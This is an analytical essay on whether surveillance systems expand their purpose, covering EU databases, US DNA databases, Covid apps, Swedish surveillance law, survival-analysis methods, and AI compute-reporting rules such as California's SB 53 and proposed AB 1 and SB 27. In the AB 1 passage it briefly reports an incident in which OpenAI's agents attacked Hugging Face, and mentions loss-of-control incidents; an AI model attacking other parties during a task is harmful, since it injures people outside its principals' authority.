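The expansion of all three databases does not prove that such databases "invariably" expand. Even if each had only a 37% chance of expanding, all three would do so about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

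The count leaves out a package of laws from 2019 that linked the databases. The package created a shared store of identity data, which national law can allow police to search to identify someone. If coders treat this as a new use of every database that feeds the store, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS have expanded too, and the share rises to at least five out of six. The founding laws of both systems already gave police access under specified conditions. Lawmakers who expect police to want the data can include that access in the founding law, which lowers the measured rate of expansion without reducing police access.

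### DNA databases in the 50 US states

By the end of the 1990s, every US state had a law setting up a police DNA database. Early laws mostly covered people convicted of sex offences and serious violence, and only a handful of states initially covered all convicted felons. By 2013, practically every state took samples from all convicted felons. That year, the US Supreme Court upheld Maryland's practice of also taking DNA from people arrested for serious crimes, and noted that 28 states had similar laws for some or all people arrested.

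All this growth is real, but it may not be an expansion of purpose. A list of qualifying offences determines whose DNA the police may store, but usually not which crimes they may use it to solve. For example, they can compare a convicted rapist's profile with traces from a burglary. As with the Danish police database, whether a longer list counts as an expansion depends on how precisely the coder describes the original purpose.

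The reported rate of expansion depends heavily on how a coder defines purpose. If between five and ten states started with all felonies, then 40 to 45 of the 50 lists grew, or 80% to 90%. A coder who treats the offence list as the purpose will report that figure, while one who treats "solving crimes" as the purpose in all 50 states will report 0%. An exact count would require reading each state's first statute, particularly its purpose clause. For collection on arrest, the share is 28 of 50 states, or 56%, and it belongs under coverage growth.

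Familial searching comes closer to a new use. When police find no exact match for a trace, they look for profiles similar enough to belong to a close relative of whoever left it. The search can lead them to people who were never in the database. California adopted the method in 2008, and about a dozen states had done so by 2020, while Maryland banned it. If each state's adoption counts as an expansion, the rate is about 12/50, or 24%. Someone who considers any search for a criminal to be within the database's purpose would put this rate at zero too.

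A count of how often surveillance systems expand should also include the times they are cut back, as happened in England and Wales. A 2001 law there let the police keep the DNA of people acquitted in court. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom in 2008, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 reversed much of this. The police now generally have to delete the profile of anyone they arrested but never charged. If someone was charged with a serious offence but not convicted, the police can usually keep the profile for three years, with a possible two-year extension. Officials removed about 1.77 million profiles, in addition to destroying the samples that Skinner and Wienroth describe.

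In the coding scheme, this is a contraction of coverage. It doesn't cancel an expansion of purpose, but a table that recorded only the growth of DNA databases would make it look as if they never shrink.

### Covid contact-tracing apps

Contact-tracing apps are a convenient group to study because journalists began listing them before anyone knew what would become of them. *MIT Technology Review* started its Covid Tracing Tracker in May 2020 and eventually listed about 50 apps, most of them national. The observation period for each app runs from its launch to its closure, rarely more than three years later. An app counts as having expanded its purpose if there is a confirmed use of its data for something other than health.

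Three such uses became well known:

- **Singapore.** In January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain data from TraceTogether, although the government had said it was only for contact tracing. A law passed in February then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.
- **Western Australia.** Police obtained data from SafeWA, which people used to check in at shops and restaurants, for two criminal investigations. The state parliament banned this in June 2021.
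- **Germany.** In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant and got the contact details of 21 guests from Luca, a private check-in app. There was no legal basis for this, and the prosecutors apologised.

For the apps in the tracker, the count is 1 out of about 50, or 2%. This excludes SafeWA and Luca, which belong to a different family because they recorded visits to places and did not detect nearby phones. The tracker had separate national apps for Australia and Germany. Including SafeWA and Luca would require a list of all check-in apps, used and unused, so dividing three by 50 to get 6% would be wrong.

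The three events would also fall into different categories of the coding scheme. Singapore's is a purpose expansion with a severity of 2, because parliament confirmed the police as a user under conditions. Western Australia's is a lawful but unmentioned use, because police relied on general powers that nobody had mentioned when the app came out. The Mainz case is a one-off abuse.

Design probably mattered. Hoepman (2021), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, distinguishes systems by where contacts are matched. In a central system such as TraceTogether, phones exchange changing pseudonyms, and a person who tests positive is asked to send the collected pseudonyms to the health authorities, whose server can turn them back into phone numbers and identities. In a decentralised system, the contacts stay on the phones. A person who tests positive uploads only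 the codes their own phone sent, and other phones check privately whether they have received any of them. The authorities' server therefore has no list of contacts for the police to obtain.

SafeWA and Luca also kept visit data on central servers, so none of the three well-known cases involved a decentralised app. If the 50 apps in the tracker were evenly split between the two designs, the rate of expansion would be 1/25, or 4%, for centralised apps and 0/25 for decentralised ones. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if each decentralised app had an 11% chance of expanding its purpose, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 25 did (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05).

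Hoepman doubts that storing data on phones removes the risk. Google and Apple built the contact-tracing technology into their operating systems, where it remains after a user deletes the app. Hoepman argues that this gives the two companies a dormant capacity for mass surveillance, and that an app's developers could still build a central system on top of it. A count of apps would miss a later use of this technology, because the apps would have closed years before.

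Poscher and colleagues foresaw the problem in their 2022 model for Germany. They reserved a category for one-off events and suggested it might have to include security agencies' access to data venues collected for Covid checks.

### Systems with a reputation for staying narrow

A fair test of the coding rules should include systems that people cite as successes, such as COVIDSafe, Australia's national contact-tracing app. A May 2020 law made it a crime to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing, and the government shut the app down in August 2022. The inspector-general for the intelligence agencies found that the agencies had picked up some of the data incidentally while collecting other material, but saw no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. COVIDSafe therefore seems to have kept to its purpose until it closed, which would make it a counterexample to the claim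 that surveillance systems "invariably" expand their purpose.

Germany's motorway toll system for lorries has recorded their journeys since 2005. The law forbids the police to seize the data, though they have repeatedly asked for it. But the Federal Statistical Office now uses the data to publish an index of lorry traffic, because it gives an early indication of how industry is doing. Because this is a new aim with a new user, it counts as a purpose expansion, though its severity is 0, as with the tsunami warnings. A campaigner would still call the system narrow, which is true of police access.

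The 1940 US census fell far short of the strict confidentiality that the census is known for and that its modern law supports. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality rules for the war, and the army used census tables for small areas when it rounded up Japanese Americans. Historians later found documents showing that in 1943 the Census Bureau had also given the Secret Service information about individual Japanese Americans in Washington. The 1940 census gets a 3, with an end date of 1947, when the wartime provision lapsed.

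One of the three systems stayed narrow, one expanded harmlessly and one expanded with terrible consequences. They were chosen for their reputations rather than drawn from a list, so "two out of three expanded" doesn't estimate how often systems expand either. But the three cases suggest that coders should check systems everybody believes to be narrow as carefully as the notorious ones.

### Why one average would mislead

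| Family | Systems | Period | Event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central EU databases | 6 | Founding law to 2026 | New aim or user, without the 2019 linking laws | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| US state DNA databases | 50 | First law to 2020 | Familial searching | About 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Contact-tracing apps | About 50 | Launch to closure | Confirmed non-health use | 1 of 50 (2%) |

Adding everything up gives 16 expansions in 106 systems, or 15%. Averaging the three percentages gives 25%. Leaving out the apps and pooling the rest gives 15 out of 56, or 27%. Each figure mostly reflects how many systems of each kind are on the list. Applying the 15% to a new database assumes that it resembles a mix of state DNA databases and pandemic apps in nearly equal numbers, plus a few systems like Eurodac. The periods covered also differ, from a couple of years for many apps to more than three decades for the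 Schengen system.

Systems within a family are not independent, because governments copy one another. New Mexico began taking DNA on arrest under a 2006 law named after Katie Sepich, a murdered student. Her mother then campaigned for similar laws in other states, and Congress later offered states money to adopt them. The EU's databases have the same lawmakers, who changed several at once in 2019. Many of the decentralised Covid apps ran on the same framework from Google and Apple, so their good record may result mostly from one design decision.

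Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent systems that would give as much information. If n systems resemble one another with a correlation of ρ, it is:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 50 state databases provide as much information as 50/5.9, or between eight and nine, independent ones. The rough margin of error around the 24% for familial searching grows from 12 percentage points to 29. Adding another 50 similar databases would raise the effective sample size only from 8.5 to 9.2. Researchers would learn more from a few databases that other governments set up for other reasons.

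## How do time and abolition change the count?

Whether Sweden is a counterexample to the claim that surveillance powers always expand depends on when the count ends. By 1989, its police had been able to tap the phones of a few people to prevent crimes for 16 years, and two official inquiries had just refused to extend this power to anyone else, but parliament extended it in 2007.

### A power that stayed narrow for decades

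The Terrorist Act of 1973, as Naarttijärvi describes it in the Verfassungsblog essay, applied to foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as suspected members of a terrorist organisation but couldn't, because they would be in danger abroad. With a court order, the police could tap their phones to make sure neither they nor their organisation engaged in terrorism while they stayed. The act usually affected no more than three people a year. Legislators admitted that it departed from established legal safeguards, and accepted it only because it affected so few people.

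After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the act to Swedish citizens and to foreigners who did not face deportation. In 1988 it concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". In 1989 a second inquiry found that wider preventive surveillance would undermine the rule of law, although it knew that terrorist attacks remained frequent.

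This restraint gave way after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Madrid and London. The 2007 act let the security service use preventive surveillance against people outside the deportation group, to stop terrorism and certain other serious crimes. A 2012 law gave law enforcement agencies access to records of past communications, including where a phone had been. It required no particular level of suspicion, only that the data be of "particular importance" for preventing, deterring or detecting crimes that could lead to two years or more in prison. The agencies could authorise the access themselves until prosecutors took over in 2019.

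A study that ended in 1989 would have coded Swedish preventive surveillance as narrow, with two official refusals as evidence. But it could only have shown that the surveillance had not expanded within 16 years, so the case should be recorded that way rather than as "never expanded". Statisticians call a case right-censored when observation ends before the event has happened, although it may happen later. Dropping the case would also be wrong, because 16 years without expansion are evidence that expansion is not always quick.

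### Does a new law expand the old one?

Sweden's 1973 rules continued separately from the 2007 act, so the power expanded after 34 years only if that act counts as an extension of the 1973 system. Regeringen's *2002 års redogörelse för tillämpningen av lagen (1991:572) om särskild utlänningskontroll* (2002), a report from the Swedish government to parliament, explains that the terrorism rules were temporary at first, became permanent in 1975 and moved to a new act on the control of foreigners in 1991. The government used the 1991 act only 23 times in its first ten years, counting new expulsion cases and reviews of old ones. Another act replaced it in 2022, and Regeringen's *Stärkt skydd mot utlänningar som utgör kvalificerade säkerhetshot* (2026) proposes longer detention under the replacement.

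A coder who follows these statutes will find a system that still applies only to foreigners after more than fifty years, while one who follows the security service's power to carry out preventive surveillance will find an expansion in 2007. If national security counts as a new aim, the system had already expanded in 1991, after 18 years. According to FECL's *New Law on Terrorism* (1991), a newsletter report, the 1991 act allowed Sweden to expel foreigners when national security required it. Surveillance could follow an expulsion order, so the police could now use it for a wider set of reasons.

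The government itself cited the old rules to argue that the measures in the 2007 act were not unprecedented, which Naarttijärvi thinks took "some very skillful cherry-picking". He found that after the first step towards preventive surveillance, each reform was defended as unexceptional by comparison with an earlier one.

This is good evidence that a narrow law can make a wider one easier to pass. But if citing an old law were enough to count as expanding it, nearly every new surveillance law would be an expansion. A workable rule is to count a new law as an expansion only if it amends the old system or takes over its data. Otherwise, coders should start a new entry and record the precedent in a separate column, so that anyone worried about a law becoming a precedent can look up how often that has happened.

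Under this rule, the 2007 act is a new system. It took effect in January 2008 and gained a new aim in October 2023, when Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2007:979)* (2023), an amendment in Sweden's official law gazette, extended it to organised crime. The amendment let courts permit surveillance to prevent murders, serious drug and weapons offences, and other crimes by criminal groups. A study that ended in 2022 would have found no new aim in 15 years, which could have led researchers to the same mistake as a study that ended in 1989.

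### Ten systems over fifteen years

Survival analysis is a set of methods for estimating the time until an event when some cases are censored. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live. Here the event is the first time a system's purpose expands.

Suppose we follow ten systems from the day each started. One expands in year 3. Governments abolish two in year 5, before either has expanded. Another expands in year 8. Three are only ten years old when the study ends, and they have not expanded. One more expands in year 15, and the last two have not expanded by then.

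The raw share is 3 out of 10, or 30%. This calculation includes the three systems that left in year 10 as if somebody had watched them for another five years and seen no expansion.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids this. Each time a system expands, we divide the number of expansions, d, by the number of systems that were still narrow and under observation just before, n. *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis*, a study of prostate cancer treatments, gives the formula, which in this case reads:

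share still narrow = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃)

In year 3, one of ten systems expands, so 9/10 stay narrow. The two abolitions leave seven systems, and in year 8 one of them expands, so 6/7 stay narrow. After year 10 only three are left, and in year 15 one of them expands, so 2/3 stay narrow. Multiplying 9/10 × 6/7 × 2/3 gives 0.51, so the estimated chance of expansion by year 15 is 49%.

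This calculation treats abolition as censoring, as though an abolished system had merely gone out of sight and might still expand. In fact it can't, which makes abolition a competing outcome. To take account of that, we keep track of the share of systems that are both narrow and still running:

1. In year 3, 10% expand and 90% remain.
2. In year 5, governments abolish two of the nine remaining systems, or 20% of the original ten, which leaves 70%.
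3. In year 8, one of the seven expands. That adds 70% × 1/7, or 10%, to the expansions and leaves 60%.
4. In year 10, three systems leave observation. They still exist, so the estimate of 60% doesn't change.
5. In year 15, one of the three systems under observation expands. That adds 60% × 1/3, or 20%.

The total is 10% + 10% + 20%, or 40%. Another 20% were abolished, and an estimated 40% are still narrow.

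| Year | Narrow and observed just before | What happens | Expanded so far, Kaplan–Meier | Expanded so far, abolition as competing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | One expands | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 9 | Governments abolish two | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 7 | One expands | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | Three leave observation | 23% | 20% |
| 15 | 3 | One expands | 49% | 40% |

The two estimates differ because Kaplan–Meier lets the surviving systems stand in for the abolished ones as well as for those that left observation.

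The three figures measure different things. The 30% is the share of these ten systems known to have expanded. The 49% is the chance that a system would expand within 15 years if governments never abolished any. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that researchers have interpreted such estimates as describing "an ideal world" without the other events. The 40% is the chance that a system will expand within 15 years when governments also abolish some, as a US president did with the order on compute reporting. This last figure is the right one for most forecasts. The remaining 60% includes both the chance that a system is abolished before it expands and the chance that it stays in use without expanding.

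The 49% also depends on the assumption that the abolished systems would have expanded at the same rate as the rest. Governments might abolish the most ambitious systems because they cause an outcry, or the most useless ones because no other agency wants the data. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the corresponding medical assumption untestable, since nobody can observe what would have happened to patients who died had they lived. We can still set limits on the figure for a world without abolition, which is 40% if neither abolished system would have expanded by year 15 and 60% if both would have.

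All of these estimates are rough because there are only three expansions. The usual margin of error around the 49% is about 45 percentage points either way, mostly because the last step depends on three systems.

The method makes a large difference for the EU's six central databases, of which three expanded. The visa system expanded 4 years after its founding law, Eurodac after about 12 and a half, and the Schengen system after nearly 15. The three young databases have gone between 7 and 9 years without expanding, if we again leave out the 2019 linking laws. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is therefore 1 in 6, or 17%, at ten years. It reaches 100% by year 15 because the only two databases known to be still unexpanded after year 9 had both expanded by then. The raw share of 50% doesn't show the slow start or how little we know about what happens later.

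### From a yearly rate to a ten-year forecast

Another way to allow for different observation periods is to divide the number of expansions by the total number of years in which a system could have expanded. The ten invented systems were narrow and under observation for a total of 96 system-years (3 + 5 + 5 + 8 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 15 + 15), so three expansions give a rate of about 3% a year.

To turn a yearly rate r into the chance of at least one expansion in t years, we calculate the chance that nothing happens in any of those years and subtract it from 1:

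chance of expansion = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

If 3% of the systems that are still narrow expand each year, then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, will have expanded after ten years. Multiplying 3% by ten gives 30%, which is too high because fewer narrow systems remain each year. If governments also abolish 2% of the narrow systems each year, the figure falls to 24%.

The formula assumes the same rate every year, which is doubtful because some systems may be much more likely to expand than others. Suppose half of them have a 6% chance of expanding each year and the other half never expand. The average rate among systems that haven't yet expanded starts at 3% and falls as more of the first half expand. After ten years, 23% of all the systems have expanded.

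Crises are a bigger problem. Sweden's inquiries refused to extend preventive surveillance in the 1980s, and parliament then passed two much wider laws within five years. The government's 2002 report shows how quickly other measures followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The UN Security Council passed a resolution on terrorist funds that month, and the EU adopted a package of sanctions in December. EU ministers adopted common rules on terrorist offences and a European arrest warrant the following June.

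Suppose that systems have a 1% chance of expanding in an ordinary year and a 21% chance in a year after a major attack. With one attack per decade, the average is 3% a year, but the ten-year forecast depends on how many attacks there are:

| Attacks in the decade | Chance of expansion within ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 42% |

A researcher who studied only a quiet decade would report 10%. Studying more databases from the same decade wouldn't correct this estimate, because none of them went through an attack either. The study needs to cover several decades, or countries that had their crises at different times.

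The effect of a crisis is also hard to date. Sweden's wider act came six years after 11 September, so a coder who looked only at the following year would have missed it. Not every crisis leads to expansion, as the refusals after Palme's murder show.

### Systems missing from today's lists

The EU's Data Retention Directive required member states to make phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years so that the police could ask for them. The EU adopted it in March 2006, and the Court of Justice declared it invalid in April 2014, so someone who compiled a list of EU surveillance laws from those in force in 2026 would miss it.

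The directive's text gained no new purpose in those eight years, although national laws differed on when the police could use the data. Lists of current systems leave out the directive. If most abolished systems also kept their original purposes, these lists would make expansion look too common. Suppose 30 of 100 databases expanded, and governments later abolished 35 of the other 70. Today's list would contain 65 databases, of which 30, or 46%, had expanded.

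The bias can also go the other way. If courts had instead struck down 15 of the 30 databases that expanded, because they expanded, the list would show 15 out of 85, or 18%. Without the old list, we can't tell which has happened.

It is also hard to say how much data retention ended in 2014. The ruling removed the EU directive, but many of the national laws remained or came back. Britain passed a replacement about three months later. *The terrifying expansion of Sweden's state surveillance*, an article from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that Sweden's parliament replaced its national law after the Court of Justice of the EU struck that down too, and says the new law fixed none of the old one's faults. Belgium adopted new rules in 2022, and one of the Court's advisers has now proposed finding several of them incompatible with EU law, according to the Court's press release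 *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). A coder should therefore record the directive as abolished but follow each country's stored data separately, or the count will include abolitions after which little changed.

An abolished system can also return. A temporary EU regime let online services voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse material. It lapsed, and in June 2026 Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) described governments' plans to revive it. In July, EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) reported that the EU had approved a regulation allowing services to resume scanning. A study that ended between the two reports would have recorded an abolition. If a system returns with the same purpose, it makes sense to count it as one system with a gap. Counting it as a new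 system would add another narrow case each time a government let a law lapse and then revived it.

### Repeated expansions and reversals

The survival estimates above cover each system only until its first expansion, so they measure the share of systems that ever expand, but not how far they expand or whether the new use lasts.

Suppose we watch another ten databases for ten years. One gains a new purpose in each of years 2, 4, 6 and 8. Another gains one in year 3 and loses it in year 7. The other eight never change. Two of the ten (20%) expanded at some point, but only one (10%) still serves an added purpose in year 10. The average is 0.5 expansions per database. Researchers should report all three figures, because a critic could quote the average as if half of the databases had expanded, and a minister could quote the 10% as if only one ever had.

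First and later expansions also need separate rates. If each reform makes the next one look normal, as Naarttijärvi found in Sweden, a system that has expanded once may be more likely to expand again. A combined rate would then overstate how likely a new system is to expand.

Here is how coders might record the main changes to the 2007 Swedish act:

| Date | Change | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | The act takes effect, with an expiry date | Start |
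| 2015 | Parliament lowers the test for members of dangerous organisations | Safeguard rollback |
| October 2023 | The act covers organised crime | First purpose expansion |
| September 2024 | The police can use more methods | No new purpose |
| June 2026 | The organised-crime section refers to a new weapons act | No event |
| October 2028 | The organised-crime section is due to lapse | Reversal, if it happens |

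The 2024 change, described in Linge's student law thesis *Prevention i det fördolda* (2024), made the surveillance more intrusive but did not give it a new aim. The 2026 amendment only updated a legal reference, so a researcher who counted amendments without reading them would have wrongly recorded an expansion.

Parliament set a five-year limit on the extension to organised crime, and Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2007:979)* (2024) repeals it from 1 October 2028. In November 2025, parliament amended the wording that will apply after that date through Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2024:562) om ändring i lagen (2007:979)* (2025), so the plan to let the extension lapse still stood.

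Coders should still wait until the reversal happens before recording it. The 2007 act was due to expire at the end of 2010, but Parliament extended it to the end of 2012 because an evaluation had found too little material for firm conclusions. In Regeringen's *Fortsatt giltighet av de tidsbegränsade lagarna om hemliga tvångsmedel* (2011), the government proposed another one-year extension because it did not expect to make a final decision on the temporary laws before they expired. In Regeringen's *Hemliga tvångsmedel mot allvarliga brott* (2014), it proposed making the temporary surveillance laws permanent, and the act is still in force.

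Even if the extension lapses on time, one part of the 2023 reform will remain unless parliament changes the law again. Before the reform, the police could use incidental information about another crime to investigate it only if the act allowed surveillance for that crime, though they could always use the information to prevent a crime. Since October 2023, prosecutors have been able to approve its use for a purpose other than that of the original permit, and the 2024 law keeps that rule. Recording a complete reversal in 2028 would therefore be wrong, because the narrower list of crimes would return without the old limit on reusing the data.

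## Which past systems resemble compute reporting?

Compute reporting is only about three years old, so its history is too short to give a base rate. The rate has to come from older systems, and choosing them requires knowing what companies report, to whom and for what purpose.

### What the rules require

Under President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, the US Commerce Department was to require companies developing very capable general-purpose models to report their training plans, security measures and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to tell it the cluster's location and total computing power.

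The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and in September proposed requiring quarterly reports. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies would also have reported their plans for the following six months.

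The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for keeping American industry ready to supply the national defence. According to its text in the Federal Register (2024), the government wanted to know whether it should encourage the development of such models, whether they were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether adversaries could use them to make weapons. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules, still listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

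The EU's AI Act is in force and has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, document the training compute and report serious incidents. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and that the Commission can amend the threshold.

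The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to determine which developers it covers, but doesn't require them to report their compute. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The stated purpose of this reporting is to keep the authorities promptly informed of risks to public safety.

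New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same compute threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

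Other rules were only proposals in December 2026. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, would add a federal definition at 10²⁶ FLOP, but White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes Congress as seemingly unable to compromise. On 7 December, California legislators introduced two bills that would go much further than the state's current law.

The first, AB 1, would cover "more companies and model development", according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that developers would have to report a wider range of incidents, within 24 hours. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services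 could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

The second, SB 27, would make large developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among research and development, serving customers, and reducing risks. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a news summary, adds that the Office of Emergency Services could limit the compute used to build more capable systems and require a minimum share for reducing risks. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options.

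| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who is covered | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Revoked | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, large clusters | Training plans, security, test results, cluster locations |
| EU AI Act | In force | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of the model, documentation, serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Incidents, summaries of internal risk assessments |
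| New York and Illinois laws | Take effect in January 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Incidents |
| California's AB 1 | Proposal | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | More kinds of incident, sooner |
| California's SB 27 | Proposal | Large developers | Monthly division of compute |

### Coding the first three years

A coder would record the US order as abolished after less than 15 months, with no known expansion. Its baseline purpose is less clear. The later emphasis on military suppliers was probably a lawful use that the public had heard little about, since the order itself had invoked the Defense Production Act. But someone who had read only the order's title, which refers to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, might see that emphasis as a new aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the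 proposed requirements as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities".

The revocation also didn't by itself erase the answers companies gave the government in the 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defence. A later use of the answers would therefore expand a system that the list records as abolished.

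None of the four surviving laws is known to have gained a new aim or user. But the order and the four laws together provide only about six system-years of observation, counted from the date each was adopted or signed. If each had a 38% chance of expanding every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no expansion in that time (0.62^6.3 ≈ 0.05). The lack of known expansions so far is therefore compatible with almost any forecast.

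Coverage has changed more. When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Maldonado cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This increase would happen without any change to the law. The number of companies that report will probably grow more slowly, because one company can train many models and California's strictest duties apply only above the revenue limit.

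Lawmakers have also changed who these laws cover. Before New York's law took effect, amendments removed its separate rule for distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they wrote into it that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Each provision of the two California bills needs its own entry, which would count only if the provision became law:

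| Proposed change | Entry |
|---|---|
| AB 1 lowers the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP | Coverage growth |
| AB 1 widens the definition of an incident | New data |
| AB 1 places evaluators inside companies | New user, if they can read the reports |
| AB 1 allows emergency orders | Doubtful |
| SB 27 requires monthly compute reports | New data |
| SB 27 allows limits on compute | New aim, if added to the existing system |

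The emergency orders are a doubtful case of expansion because, under SB 53, incident reports were already meant to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Ordering a company to contain an incident is arguably a response. But deciding how fast companies may develop AI goes beyond SB 53's stated purposes.

How SB 27 is coded depends on how the legislature passes it. If the bill amends the SB 53 system or uses its reports, the limits on compute would count as a purpose expansion. If it sets up a separate system, the limits would be part of that system's original purpose, and the coder would note SB 53 only as a precedent. The final wording could change the recorded rate of expansion without changing what officials can do.

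The severity scale also fits these bills badly, because it measures what happens to the people in the data, and compute reports describe hardly any people. Limits on compute could cost a developer billions of dollars, yet they would score only 1, since the same office would use the reports for a related task.

### Is a new power creep if lawmakers announce it?

Koops defines function creep as the transformation of a system without people sufficiently acknowledging it. SB 27 hardly fits that definition. White reports that Senator Josh Becker presented the bill at a press conference with the state's attorney general, and the bill's aim is clear from the title of his office's announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses both bills in *RTFB*, says SB 27 could seriously slow the progress of AI and that this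 is "the point."

Ordinary lawmaking can look like function creep when people expect the first law to be final. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. If so, a tougher law based on that evidence would partly fulfill SB 53's original purpose.

But the evidence behind AB 1 came largely from sources other than SB 53's required reports. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about such incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. AB 1's wider definition can therefore be seen as a fix for a reporting requirement that missed the incidents it was meant to cover.

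A developer that accepted SB 53 because it required only reports could still object if later laws openly went further, because a slippery slope in Volokh's sense can consist entirely of openly passed laws. SB 53 has already given California an office that receives the reports, a legal definition of a frontier developer and a threshold that a new bill can lower. These make further regulation easier to write and administer.

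It is hard to tell how much reporting requirements contributed to SB 27. Mowshowitz writes that the bill would have been far outside what was politically acceptable a year earlier, and attributes the change to events. Legislators might have proposed limits on compute after the same incidents even if they had never required reports. Posner and Vermeule made a similar point about emergency powers.

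A forecast should still count expansions that were passed openly. A company planning for the next ten years needs to know whether officials will use its reports to limit its compute, even if they announce this publicly.

### One system belongs to many classes

California's system can be classed as a state law, a duty on businesses, a confidential government file or a response to a feared catastrophe. Each of these reference classes may have a different rate of expansion.

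Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A non-smoker with heart disease, for example, belongs to one class with a high chance of reaching eighty and another with a low chance. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. His solution is to treat probabilities as conditional from the start. SB 53 then has no single chance of expanding, only a chance given that it is a state law, another given that its reports are confidential, and so on. This removes the question of which figure is the true one, but a forecaster still has to decide which conditions to rely on.

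The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This is sensible, but narrow classes soon run out of cases. Suppose we have a list of 100 past reporting duties:

| Class | Duties | Expanded | Rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | 60 | 12 | 20% | 10 points |
| Dangerous technologies | 30 | 15 | 50% | 18 points |
| Both | 10 | 3 | 30% | 28 points |

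SB 53 would belong to all three classes. The last describes it best, but the estimate for that class has such a wide margin of error that the true rate could easily be 20% or 50%. Adding more conditions would eventually leave a class containing only SB 53, whose rate is unknown until we see what happens.

The choice of which past systems to compare can also bring back the bias that a complete list was meant to remove. An opponent of compute reporting can compare it to police databases, a supporter can compare it to statistical surveys, and both can quote an accurate rate of expansion. It is better to choose the relevant traits before looking at the outcomes, and to have a reason why each trait should affect the chance of expansion.

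### Which traits matter?

A new use usually requires an agency that wants the data and a law that allows it access. Five traits affect how likely this is: whether the data describe firms or people, how many parties report, how sensitive the data are, how useful they are to other agencies, and how the law limits sharing.

The main difference between compute reports and databases such as Eurodac is that the databases hold records on individuals, while compute reports are written by AI developers about their own models. Police can use a fingerprint in almost any investigation, but the size of a training run wouldn't help them identify a burglary suspect. The central EU databases, half of which expanded in the earlier count, therefore seem a poor match for compute reporting.

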